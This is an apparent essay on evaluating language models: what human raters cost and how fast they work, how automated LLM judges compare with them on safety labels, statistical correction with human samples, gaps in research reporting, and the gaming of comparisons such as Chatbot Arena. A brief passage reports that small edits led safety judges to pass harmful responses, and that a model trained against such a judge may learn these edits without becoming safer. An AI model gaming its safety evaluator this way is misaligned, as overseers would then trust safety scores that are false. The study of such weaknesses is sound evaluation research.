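Expert time costs far more, though rates vary widely between countries and professions. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal advice in Chinese, researchers paid undergraduates $7 an hour and reviewers with master's degrees in law $15. Yang and colleagues valued the time of the lawyers in their study at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on which organisation had supplied them. Their total of about $48,500 is an estimate of the time's value, since many of the lawyers worked for free. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

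| Rater | Hourly rate | Cost of 760 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate in China | $7 | $5,320 |
| Law graduate in China | $15 | $11,400 |
| Crowdworker in the budget above | $20 | $15,200 |
| Lawyer, lower rate | $125 | $95,000 |
| Oncologist, highest rate cited | $500 | $380,000 |
| Lawyer, higher rate | $1,000 | $760,000 |

A company can't get the lower figures by replacing American oncologists with Chinese law graduates, because each group can judge only its own subject. Experts may also need more than two minutes per label. Unell and colleagues assume five minutes for medical texts, and at that rate the oncologists would cost $950,000.

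Some researchers pay raters per item, which gives them a reason to hurry. For *RAVEL* (2026), writing experts with at least a bachelor's degree earned $10 for scoring nine texts. At that rate, 22,800 judgements would cost about $25,300.

### How long it takes

Forty crowdworkers each rating for four hours a day would finish the 760 hours in about five days. This pace is realistic for simple work. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers labelled opinions in German restaurant reviews and completed each study within two days. Students, who worked for course credit, took several weeks.

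Expert evaluation is harder to speed up by spending more, because experts have other jobs. If 20 specialists can each spare two hours a week, the same 760 hours of work take 19 weeks.

Preparation adds more time. The 160 hours of researchers' time in the budget is four weeks' work for one person, so even the crowdworkers' study takes about five weeks. Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a study that began when the first came out could have ended after the second replaced it. Slow results were already a problem in 2023, when Anthropic complained that HELM, a set of tests run by volunteers at Stanford, could take months to evaluate a new model. A developer who wants human ratings before a release needs to have the interface, guidelines and trained raters ready beforehand.

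### How an automated judge works

An automated judge is a language model that rates responses in place of a person. Researchers give it the prompt, the response and the guidelines, and tell it to choose one of the permitted labels. A program then counts its labels as it would a person's. The judge can give absolute ratings or make pairwise comparisons, and researchers often add example judgements or ask for a reason.

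Automated grading can be very cheap. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 2,304 long research reports for $629, or about 27 cents each. People checked 12 reports against an average of 308 criteria per report, with two people labelling each criterion. If all 2,304 reports had that many criteria and each label took a minute, grading them all this way would take over 23,000 person-hours.

Automated judges save less money when people can do the work quickly and the model is expensive. In the study of restaurant reviews, labels from three crowdworkers cost £0.41 per example, including fees. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about $0.36 per example, and a model on their own hardware at most $0.0025. At those prices, judging each of the 7,600 responses in the budget once would cost about $2,700 with GPT-5.2 Pro or at most $19 with the self-hosted model, compared with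 $15,200 for the human raters' pay.

Automated judges also save time. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which an automated judge evaluated clinical texts in 96% less time than experts. It also cites a software engineering study in which models could replace only 9% to 33% of the human labelling without significantly changing agreement between raters, even when the model's confidence determined which items went to people. The time saved therefore depends on how many labels researchers will accept without human checking.

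### Automated fact-checking

SAFE, an automated fact-checker from 2024, runs five searches for each claim in a response. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) tested it on 786 biographical claims, each also judged by three people. SAFE cost $0.49 per response, about an eighth of the $4 that Min and colleagues paid freelancers to check a biography in 2023. It took 28 minutes per response, longer than the freelancers needed, but many copies can run at once.

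SAFE agreed with the majority of the three people on 84.5% of the claims. BAFE, a newer checker that the researchers built themselves, ran one search per claim and agreed on 89.3%. The researchers found that SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and suggested that too many results can distract the model.

These agreement rates don't show who was right on the roughly 122 claims where SAFE and the people disagreed, because the researchers used the majority vote as the correct answer. Some of those disagreements may be human errors. Jain and colleagues' study is more useful here because they scored people and a different AI checker against the same answers. The checker was right more often than the majority of raters. An automated fact-checker with access to search can therefore be more accurate than the crowdworkers it replaces, although people did better on the sentences where the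 checker in that study was least confident.

### JUDGE-BENCH and the safety problem

Safety judgements have been a harder test for automated judges. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared the judgements of 11 then-current models with human ratings from 20 datasets, together named JUDGE-BENCH. They gave the models the original raters' instructions where available, and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement on labels such as "safe" and "unsafe".

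GPT-4o did well on some tasks. Its kappa was 0.84 on one instruction-following set and 0.72 on QAGS, which tests whether summaries are factually consistent. A typical person's agreement with the combined human judgement on QAGS was 0.74, so GPT-4o had little room to improve on that task.

Toxicity and safety were among the qualities on which the models agreed least with people. In the main results, none of the six models had a kappa above 0.01 on medical safety, and all six scored below zero on the two sets of DICES conversations rated by ordinary raters. GPT-4o scored −0.24 and −0.22 on those two sets. People don't agree closely on DICES either, but a typical person's agreement with the group was 0.27 and 0.32.

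A judge that guessed at random would have a kappa of about 0. Scores below 0 suggest that the models applied a different standard from the raters, or that the labels were matched incorrectly. Models often declined to judge sensitive conversations, and the researchers replaced each missing answer with a random label. This pushes kappa towards 0, so refusals don't explain the negative scores.

When rating on a scale, the models used as judges also agreed more with non-experts than with experts, perhaps because the models and non-experts both relied on surface features of the text. The models agreed with people more about human-written text than about model-written text, which is the only kind judged when evaluating a language model.

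### Newer judges

Some results from 2026 are much better than those in JUDGE-BENCH, whose models are now obsolete. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), automated judges and people labelled the severity of harm in 80 examples. For final responses, the judges' scores correlated with people's scores at 0.82, while people's scores correlated with each other at 0.78. When the researchers reduced the scores to "safe" and "unsafe", kappa between judges and people was 0.74. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) also found close agreement between people and larger models on basic quality and security tasks, where the best model had an F1 of about 0.96.

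With only 80 examples, the difference between 0.82 and 0.78 may be due to chance. The examples were also balanced, whereas unsafe responses are rare in ordinary use. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If half the responses are unsafe, about 95% of its flags are correct. If 3% are unsafe, about 36% are correct.

Agreement can also come from similar standards rather than from following the guidelines. Alloula and colleagues tested this on 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by changing the safety policy in the judges' instructions. Under one new policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, including a request for help with self-harm. On a set of 779 prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their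 verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed about 5%.

The judges were about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, which suggests that they had learned a standard during training and mostly kept to it. They could understand the rules, because they changed their answers more than twice as often when the researchers kept the same rules but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with category 1 or 2. Most of the tests used requests from users rather than responses from models, though the researchers report similar results for responses.

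A company may write its own policy, give it to an automated judge, and get scores based on another developer's policy. Researchers can't detect this from high agreement with people on ordinary items, because both policies give the same result on most of them. They can check for it by including items on which their own policy is unusual.

Alloula and colleagues found that automated judges used new facts more readily than new rules. Explaining slang and events from after July 2024 raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06 on a set of prompts about these topics. Explaining regional terms that were probably already in the models' training data made no consistent difference.

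Judges also disagree about advice that looks harmless. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* tested six judges on responses by GPT-4o-Mini to questions in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other five judges were much more lenient. GPT-4o-Mini, judging its own responses, gave all of them the same safety label in all six languages. The judges agreed more on violence and other obvious harms. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right, but a developer's safety score would depend on the judge chosen.

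*aipsy-judge* (2026) also reports that none of three frontier models reliably graded safety in mental-health conversations. Its evidence is weaker because the researchers were promoting their own judge and had not yet compared that judge with ratings from several people. All these studies used models older than those that led Epoch AI's index in November 2026. Newer models may follow an unfamiliar policy better, but developers would have to test them to find out.

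### Correcting a judge with human labels

Researchers can use a judge with known errors if they measure how far it is off. They have the judge label a large set of responses, then have both people and the judge label a smaller random sample. The corrected rate is

judge's rate on the large set + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose the judge flags 4% of 10,000 responses as unsafe. On 500 other responses from the same source, the labels are as follows:

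| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: unsafe | 14 | 11 | 25 |
| People: safe | 4 | 471 | 475 |
| Total | 18 | 482 | 500 |

People flagged 5.0% of the sample and the judge flagged 3.6%, so the judge's rate is 1.4 points too low. Adding those 1.4 points to 4% gives a corrected rate of 5.4%.

The correction is uncertain too, because another sample of 500 would give a slightly different gap. To calculate the margin of error, score each response in the sample as 1 if only people flagged it, −1 if only the judge did, and 0 if they agreed. The standard error is then

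√(variance of these scores / 500 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 10,000).

The variance is 0.0298, so the standard error is about 0.8 points and the 95% margin is about 1.6 points. With the 500 human labels alone, the estimate would be 5.0%, with a 95% margin of 1.9 points.

#### Why the gain is small

The judge's 10,000 extra labels have about the same effect as 250 extra responses rated by people. The judge missed 11 of the 25 responses that people flagged, so its labels don't predict human ratings well enough to add more. Labelling more responses with the same judge would barely reduce the margin of error. It would still be about 1.5 points with an unlimited number, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the sample of 500.

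A better judge helps much more. If people and the judge each flagged 25 responses and had 23 in common, and the judge flagged 5% of the large set, the margin would fall to about 0.9 points. Researchers would need about 2,300 responses rated by people to match that without a judge. A bad judge can make the estimate less precise than using no judge. If its flags in the example were unrelated to people's, the margin would grow to about 2.5 points.

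Whether a small gain from an automated judge is worth the money depends on how much the human raters are paid. Having three people rate another 250 responses at two minutes each takes 25 hours, which costs $500 for crowdworkers at $20 an hour and $12,500 for oncologists at $500 an hour. At the lower and higher prices in the study of restaurant reviews, having an automated judge rate 10,500 responses costs about $26 and $3,780. In this example, the more expensive judge would cost far more than the extra ratings from crowdworkers, but far less than those from oncologists.

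#### What the correction needs

The sample that people rate must be drawn at random from the same source as the large set. If the researchers pick easy responses, the judge will make fewer mistakes on them and the correction will be too small. Each model tested also needs its own sample, since a judge may be more lenient towards one model than another. With 500 responses per sample, people must rate 1,000 responses to compare two models.

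Unell and colleagues describe a general version of the method, prediction-powered inference, which combines such a correction with a margin of error. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that estimates improve when researchers use the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels. For example, a response to which the judge assigns a 45% probability of being unsafe counts as 0.45 of a flag instead of zero. The study's main tests combined 300 to 500 human judgements with model labels for about 3,000 to 4,300 texts.

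To decide whether to use an automated judge, researchers may first want to know how closely it agrees with people. Metric Match, a method from Unell and colleagues, reduces the number of human labels needed to measure this. It draws 20 random samples and has several other models label every item in the full set. It then picks the sample on which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them over the full set, and people label only that sample.

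On average, this method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than a random sample to reach the same accuracy. In one medical example, it needed 25 labels instead of 50, which saves $1,041.67 if each label takes five minutes and labeling costs $500 an hour. In individual trials, however, it beat a random sample only 53.8% of the time, so a team that uses it once can't count on a better estimate.

### Can judges replace raters?

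The strongest argument for replacing human raters with automated judges is that human raters are a poor standard. Crowdworkers miss factual errors, and some secretly use a language model. Safety raters may also have to read disturbing text all day. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) warn against adopting automated judges too quickly, but accept that they are generally cheaper and could spare people some of the most harmful work.

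They also point out that if human labels are unreliable, agreement with them proves little. Their example is SummEval, a set of human ratings of summaries that researchers often use to test automated judges. The original raters scored five summaries at a time from 1 to 5, using a definition of fluency. Later researchers had judges score one or two summaries at a time, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some changed the definition or left it out. Agreement between the judges and the human raters is hard to interpret because they rated the summaries under different conditions.

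This is a reason to collect better human labels, but it doesn't make judges' labels more accurate. A judge is also, in effect, a single rater who labels everything. In a large group of people, strict and lenient raters partly balance out, but a judge repeats the same mistake on every similar response. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models scored 300 responses three times each. They gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the responses, but their scores correlated with people's at only 0.28 and 0.34. These judges were far weaker than current ones and the responses came from a version of GPT-2, so the low correlations are out of date. But if a model gives the same answer each time, repeating the judgement can't remove its bias.

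Adding a second judge isn't a reliable solution either. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* found that automated judges that checked other judges' verdicts were largely ineffective. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges give higher scores to responses from their own family of models, so a panel of related judges may share this bias. They also cite a study in which small changes to harmful responses led safety judges to label up to 100% of them harmless. A model trained to score well with such a judge may learn to make these changes instead of becoming safer.

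Automated judges make most sense for frequent tests on a criterion where people have already checked their grades, such as whether each new version of a model produces more violent content. People should still rate a fresh sample when the model, the policy or the kind of prompt changes. OpenAI used both automated grades and human ratings in its study of safe-completions.

The people who check a judge also need to be better at the task than the judge. The correction moves the judge's rate towards the human rate, even when the judge's rate is closer to the truth. If an AI fact-checker finds most of the false statements and hurried crowdworkers miss half of them, the "corrected" error rate will be about half the true one. The money would be better spent on fewer, more careful ratings. Having an oncologist rate each of 500 medical responses once, at five minutes each and $500 an hour, would cost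 about $20,800, compared with $15,200 for crowdworkers to rate 7,600 responses three times and miss many of the errors.

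## Reporting a study so that others can repeat it

Researchers have to publish what they used and what they did so that readers can check the arithmetic and find out whether other raters would reach the same result. Readers also need this information to tell whether careful oncologists or hurried crowdworkers produced a score.

### What a stranger needs

Suppose a team reports that its new model won 60% of comparisons on health questions, and a stranger wants to repeat the study.

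| What to publish | Why the stranger needs it |
|---|---|
| All prompts, including hidden instructions, and how the team chose them | A win rate on trick questions differs from one on ordinary questions |
| Exact model versions, dates and settings | One product name can cover several versions, and a low limit on output can cut responses short |
| The responses themselves | The developer may withdraw the model |
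| Guidelines, in the wording that raters saw | Raters may or may not have counted omissions as errors |
| The interface, as screenshots or code | The order of responses and the choice of buttons can affect answers |
| How the team recruited, trained and paid raters | Pay per item and time per item show how carefully people could work |
| Every rater's labels, with an anonymous code for each rater | Averages hide disagreement and strict raters |
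| Who or what the team excluded, and under which rule | Exclusions can change which model wins |
| The analysis, preferably as code | 110 wins, 70 losses and 20 ties can give 55%, 60% or 61% |

The materials someone needs to repeat a study depend on what they want to check. The raw labels, exclusions and analysis code are enough to recalculate the reported result. They also need the responses, guidelines, interface and recruitment details to check whether other people would agree with the original raters. Testing whether the models still behave the same way also requires the prompts and settings, and the models must still be available.

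The team may have to keep some of the material private, such as users' conversations or prompts that reliably produce dangerous instructions. It can still describe that material, report how much there is and publish the labels.

### What papers report

In 2026 two groups checked how much of this information researchers publish. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) started with 9,172 papers from the main conferences on language technology between 2023 and 2025. They used language models to find papers in which people judged long pieces of generated text, then sampled from the 2024 and 2025 papers. Five people read 284 of these in full and recorded whether each paper reported 20 details of its human evaluation.

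| Detail | Share of the 284 papers |
|---|---|
| Criteria that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines | about 50% |
| Inter-rater agreement | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | about 30% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Whether an ethics board reviewed the study | 11% |
| Statistical measures, such as a margin of error | 9% |

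The median paper reported seven of the 20 details. Only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20. Among papers that gave the numbers, the median study had 170 items and three raters, but the number of items ranged from 10 to 23,040. No paper used a power analysis to choose its sample size. The margin of error calculated earlier for 170 comparisons was 7.5 points, so many of these studies could have detected only large differences.

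Among papers that described their raters' backgrounds, 13% used their own authors, who had an interest in the result. Half used domain experts, but Mei and colleagues accepted each paper's description of who counted as an expert.

The coding was lenient because a paper got credit for saying anything at all about a detail, even if another researcher couldn't have used the information. In this respect, reporting is worse than the median of seven details suggests. But Mei and colleagues also counted details as unreported when they didn't apply to a study. For example, a team that asks its own students to rate responses has no recruitment platform to name. Mei and colleagues expected most studies to report about 15 or 16 of the details, which is a fairer standard than 20.

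The readers' answers were somewhat noisy. On five test papers, the three assistants matched the two lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. One person then read each paper, and a lead researcher rechecked 105 of them. Readers recorded only the first human evaluation in each paper, so they would have missed a better-documented one later in the paper. These errors could shift a figure such as 29% by several points, but they are unlikely to explain a median as low as seven.

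A more serious limit is that Mei and colleagues examined only papers from language-research conferences. Habits may be better or worse in medical journals, at general machine learning conferences and in developers' own safety reports.

#### A longer and broader count

Kunilovskaya and colleagues covered a longer period and more kinds of work. They examined 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025, including many in which people labelled data to build a dataset rather than to evaluate a model. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details, at a cost of €8,300. To check its work, 12 people labelled 41 papers by hand and then resolved their disagreements. Gemini agreed with the resolved labels (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606) about as well as the people had agreed with one another beforehand (0.585). Extracting these details is evidently hard for people too, partly because many papers describe their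 methods vaguely.

Both groups found that researchers usually report the size of a study but often leave out what a reader needs to judge its quality. Papers reported the number of items for 86.0% of the labelling tasks that Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined, almost the same share as in Mei and colleagues' papers. Guidelines were available for only 34.1% of tasks, and papers reported raters' language proficiency for 24.0%. Both groups also found that papers often omit raters' pay and the agreement between raters. The two groups drew on many of the same conferences, so their similar results are weaker evidence than results from separate sources would be.

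Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that recruitment was reported for 90.4% of tasks, while only 35% of the papers Mei and colleagues reviewed named a platform. The figures probably differ because a statement such as "we recruited students" describes how the researchers found raters without naming a platform.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that, throughout the period, researchers who evaluated a model documented their raters less thoroughly than those who built a dataset. This gap matters because a paper's main claim often depends on the evaluation. Researchers also increasingly use human ratings to test automated judges, and Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting in those studies.

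Neither count distinguishes steps researchers skipped from steps they took but didn't report. Only 6% of the papers Mei and colleagues examined described filtering out bad data. The other 94% may include studies in which researchers removed careless raters without reporting it, which would be worse for a reader than no filtering.

### Attempts to repeat published evaluations

The clearest test of a report is whether another team can use it to repeat the study. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues planned to have pairs of laboratories repeat published human evaluations to learn what makes results reproducible. They searched two leading publications in language research for papers from 2018 to 2022 and found 177 candidates. They excluded 61, including studies that used specialists such as doctors and studies that would have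 cost over $2,000 in rater pay.

Belz and colleagues narrowed their selection to 116 papers, and fewer than 5% of these contained enough public information to repeat the study. The number of raters was unclear in 59 papers, and the type of rater was unclear in 37. Belz and colleagues therefore emailed the authors to ask for the responses that raters had seen, the interface or form, details of the raters, and the total cost.

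| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Candidates after the first filter | 116 |
| Authors replied | 45 |
| Authors supplied enough for detailed study | 20 |
| At least one experiment with all the necessary details | 15 |

Reminders to the other 71 authors went unanswered. Of the authors who replied, 16 couldn't send the responses or the interface. Most often, a student had run the study, had since moved on, and hadn't kept the files. Some company researchers couldn't share material for business reasons. In eight cases the correspondence stalled. Reiter (2023), one of the researchers on the project, calls the lack of replies shocking in the blog post *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* and suspects that many researchers see papers mainly as a way to improve their CVs. The lost files suggest a less cynical explanation for at least some of the failures.

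From the 15 papers, Belz and colleagues chose six experiments to repeat. While preparing to repeat them, they found flaws in five, and Reiter reports that a partner later found one in the sixth. One team had randomised the order of the items incorrectly. In another experiment, the published figures made systems look better or worse than they were. Elsewhere, researchers had combined judgements by picking a preferred rater instead of averaging. One team had banned raters who failed an improvised attention check from doing more work, but kept the work they had already done.

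Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such errors are, and they weren't a random sample, because they came from researchers who had answered their email and kept their files. Reiter thinks it plausible that these researchers care more about their research than those who never replied, in which case the average study is worse. Published corrections are very rare. Reiter learned from staff at one of the two publications that it had corrected the experimental results of one paper between 2013 and 2022.

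#### How closely the results matched

Belz and colleagues abandoned their plan to repeat existing studies. Repeating a flawed study exactly would have reproduced its errors, and fixing the errors would have made it a different study. Instead, they decided to standardise and correct existing studies, have two laboratories run each one, and compare the two new results. The comparison can show whether a method gives stable results, but not whether the published result was right.

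Volunteers from other teams have repeated some published evaluations through a series of shared tasks, ReproGen and its successor ReproNLP. *The 2022 Reprogen Shared Task On Reproducibility Of Evaluations In NLG* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2022) reports five such studies from six registered teams. Some matched the original results much better than others. Two repetitions of the same study can also give very different results. These studies are few and predate most models in current use, so they can't establish a general success rate.

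"Matched" can also mean several things. For a single score, the project planned to use the coefficient of variation, which is

(standard deviation of the scores) / (average of the scores),

with a correction for small samples. Suppose a model's average rating is 4.0 in the original study and 3.6 in the repetition. The standard deviation is 0.28 and the average 3.8, so the coefficient is about 7% before the correction. If a rival's rating also drops by 0.4, from 3.5 to 3.1, the new raters were probably just stricter, and the first model still leads by half a point. In another study, two models might score 4.0 and 3.9 at first and 3.9 and 4.0 the second time. The coefficient is then under 2%, but the winner has changed. The project therefore also planned to check whether each stated conclusion held.

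### The labels nobody could find

Losing files can affect new studies as well as old ones. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Fujitsu study, tested whether a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity can predict unsafe responses. Automated judges labelled the responses as safe or unsafe. For one test, in which users pressed the model over several turns to agree with them, the draft submitted for review also gave figures for human agreement.

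Li and colleagues later couldn't find the completed label sheets behind those figures, so they removed the result and now describe the human check only as a proposal. They also have no record of the raters' expertise, recruitment or pay, or of any ethics review.

Human labels would have been especially useful on this test because the automated judges agreed least on it. The average kappa between pairs of judges was 0.44, compared with 0.72 or more on the other four tests. Two judges agreed well with each other (0.80), while the third agreed poorly with both (0.24 and 0.28). Without human labels, it is hard to tell which judges were right.

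The lost labels might not have settled the question. Li and colleagues later saved a set of the judges' labels, in which only two of 200 responses are labeled unsafe. A rater who clicked "safe" every time would have matched 99% of those labels. Still, it was right to remove the figures and explain why, rather than just delete them. A reader of the draft could not have known that the evidence was missing. If the journal or conference had required the raw labels with the submission, someone would have noticed the problem while a copy might still have existed.

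### Datasheets and checklists

The most detailed remedy is the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a form on which researchers describe one experiment. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) presents the third version. Its five sections cover the paper and its resources, the systems under test, the sample and the raters, the criteria, and ethics. Most questions are multiple choice, which makes experiments easier to compare. Researchers are asked, for example, whether they selected responses at random, by a fixed rule or by hand, and what results their power calculation gave.

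Researchers should ideally fill in the form after the design is final but before rating begins, and update it if something changes, such as the number of raters. The first version is then a public record of the plan, so readers can see whether the team changed its exclusions or analysis after looking at the results. Other teams can use the final version to repeat the study.

The datasheet's section on criteria takes the most work because researchers complete it again for each criterion. This repetition is needed because two studies can both measure "fluency" and mean different things by it. The second version of the datasheet asked for the exact definition that raters saw and the number of points on the scale. It had 29 general questions and 17 more per criterion (Shimorina and Belz, 2022, *The Human Evaluation Datasheet*), so a study with five criteria required 114 answers.

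Belz and colleagues found that researchers could think they had filled in HEDS completely even though their descriptions were too general for others to follow. They suggest having someone outside the team fill in the form from the paper and noting where that person gets stuck. The form's five questions about the systems under test cover the type of input and output, the task and the languages, but not the model's version or settings, so anyone who uses HEDS for a chat model should add those.

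ConSiDERS, a framework by Elangovan and colleagues, comes with a checklist and is more useful for designing a study than for recording one. The name stands for consistency, scoring criteria, differentiating between models, user experience, responsible AI, and scalability. To check consistency, for example, Elangovan and colleagues recommend having a few experts independently apply the guidelines to some of the items. If the experts disagree, the guidelines probably need rewriting before the full study. A team could use ConSiDERS to plan its evaluation before collecting ratings, while the design can still be fixed, and HEDS to document it.

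### Have checklists changed practice?

Since 2022, the main language-research conferences have asked authors to complete a Responsible NLP Checklist, which includes questions about human annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved when it arrived. They gave each labelling task a score,

(applicable details that the paper reports) / (all applicable details),

and fitted a trend to the years before 2022. Then they compared later scores with where that trend would have led.

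Scores had been rising since 2018. They rose slightly more in 2022, then improved more slowly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist brought a substantial immediate improvement. Reporting levelled off at about the same time for datasets too, so the slowdown wasn't just a result of more papers evaluating models.

The checklist may still have helped, since improvement might have slowed even more without it. A four-year trend is also an unreliable guide to the next four years. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had introduced a similar checklist in 2021, so some researchers may have already changed their habits. But the result suggests that a checklist alone isn't enough. Mei and colleagues point out that authors fill in such checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely check the answers. Having a reviewer open the label file and count the raters would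 help more than adding another question to the form.

Researchers also have little incentive to fill in the form. People who tried the first version of HEDS mostly found it straightforward but a lot of extra work. Shimorina and Belz acknowledge that filling it in mainly helps later researchers rather than the team that does it, and they expect many to avoid it unless a conference requires it. They planned a shorter form that would take about half the effort. Belz and Thomson reply that the form gets much quicker to fill in with practice and that its benefits far outweigh the effort.

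Teams that develop models have a stronger objection. If they release a new version every few weeks, they may have replaced a model by the time they finish documenting its evaluation. Mei and colleagues accept that such teams may reasonably put speed first, but still want them to provide basic documentation whenever people do the rating, and to say openly what they left out.

One paper offers a sample paragraph about its own study as the minimum to report, covering the raters, their training, their agreement and the analysis. The paragraph gives agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, with a kappa of 0.54, but the methods section gives 81% and 0.51 for what appears to be the same exercise. Such mismatches are easy to introduce. Generating the numbers directly from the saved labels would prevent them and take less time than copying by hand.

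The objection about speed is convincing for a quick internal test that decides which of two drafts to develop further, but much weaker for a result that a company publishes to show that its model is safe. An extra day of a researcher's time would add $600, or about 2%, to the $31,500 budget in the previous section. Most of the material already exists when the study ends, since the team needed guidelines, an interface and a file of labels to run it. Saving these in one folder that day takes minutes, whereas Belz and colleagues spent months asking for such files and often learned that they no longer existed.

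## Comparing models from different developers

In 2025, Yuan and colleagues reported that human reviewers rated 85% of the responses from OpenAI's o3 as safe. *LaMDA* (2022) reported that crowdworkers rated 86% of 48,348 responses from LaMDA, an early Google chat model, as safe. Ranking the two models by these percentages would put LaMDA slightly ahead of o3, which OpenAI released in 2025.

The two percentages come from different tests. The table lists both alongside the safety ratings from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of models that anyone could download.

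| | *LaMDA* | *Llama 2* | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Crowdworkers' conversations with the model, some ordinary and some meant to break it | About 2,000 adversarial prompts | 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from ChatGPT users |
| Raters | Crowdworkers | Three per response, with a majority vote | Three to five outside reviewers per pair of responses |
| Standard | Google's safety rules | Meta's guidelines | The reviewers' own judgement |
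| Labels | Safe, or unsafe because of harm, bias or misinformation | 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 are safety violations | 0 to 3, where 2 and 3 count as safe |
| Compared with | The same model with less training | Other companies' models, including ChatGPT | OpenAI's own models |

Google's crowdworkers marked 1,260 responses as misinformation, which counted as unsafe. OpenAI asked its reviewers to consider only whether a response could enable harm. A wrong date for a battle could therefore count against LaMDA's safety but not o3's. Google also asked crowdworkers whether each response made sense. It instructed them to fail any response that seemed factually wrong and, when in doubt, to fail the response, so one false statement could lower LaMDA's scores for both sense and safety.

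Agreement figures don't help to rank the studies either. Yuan and colleagues reported none. Meta used a version of Gwet's coefficient, which averaged 0.92 for Llama 2's responses and was lower for models that broke the rules more often. This coefficient tends to be high when nearly all the labels are the same, so the pattern could appear even if the raters judged every model's responses equally accurately.

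Outsiders can't easily settle the matter by rerunning the tests. Google never released LaMDA for download, and OpenAI published its rating form but not the 2,000 user-written prompts. Llama 2 is still available, so anyone can collect new responses from it. Some newer reports, such as the 2026 one on A.X K2, have no human safety percentage to compare because a language model judged the responses.

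### What each developer gets to choose

Developers test their models partly to find out whether training worked, so it makes sense for them to apply their own policy and compare a new model with their previous one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 Thinking and o3. But a customer can't learn from such a result whether GPT-5 Thinking is safer than a model from Google or Anthropic.

A model trained to follow its developer's policy has an advantage when raters apply that policy. Meta acknowledged in *Llama 2* that its content standards probably favoured its own models. It also had GPT-4 compare responses, because GPT-4 was "not subject to our own guidance". This replaced Meta's standards with those OpenAI had trained into GPT-4, and OpenAI's ChatGPT was one of the models being compared. OpenAI later showed reviewers no policy, which is better, though OpenAI still chose the prompts and both models.

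Developers can also compare a new model with a competitor's six-month-old one, leave out a competitor that would win, and publish while they are ahead. Even careful tests mislead readers if the developer publishes only the best result. Suppose a developer runs five separate studies of two equally good models, with 170 comparisons in each and no ties. Each win rate has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the best of the five will average about 54.5%. If the developer publishes only that result, readers can't tell that the lead is due to luck.

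### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public voting site that opened in 2023 and later became LMArena, is the nearest thing to a common human test of language models. Visitors type any prompt, read responses from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site converts the votes into Bradley–Terry scores. Prompts for every company's models come from the same public, and no developer writes the questions or hires the voters.

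A high rank on the site became valuable advertising, which gave developers a reason to seek one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some large developers could test several unreleased versions of a model on the site at once and didn't have to publish the scores. They counted 27 private versions tested by Meta and ten by Google from January to March 2025, but none by academic laboratories.

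Singh and colleagues tested the effect of this by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained several places by luck. But a 17-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 52%, an advantage few users would notice.

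The advantage may be larger when the versions differ. Two versions of a bigger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much a developer could raise its best score by testing many versions: about 100 points with ten versions in a simulation in one passage, and about 50 points with 20 versions in another.

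A developer may submit several versions of a model to a voting site and release the one that scores highest. If all the versions are equally good, the winner's lead is luck and should disappear once the site scores the released model on new votes alone. If the versions differ in quality, voters will still prefer the winner when new votes are collected. Its score is then accurate, but the developer had an advantage over a competitor with one submission because it learned what voters like before choosing what to release.

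Frequent testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. The researchers also trained models on different proportions of Arena data. Raising the proportion from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, an automatically judged test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The models improved little on other tasks, which suggests that developers can train a model to do better on Arena-style prompts without making it much better overall, though people didn't judge the responses in this experiment.

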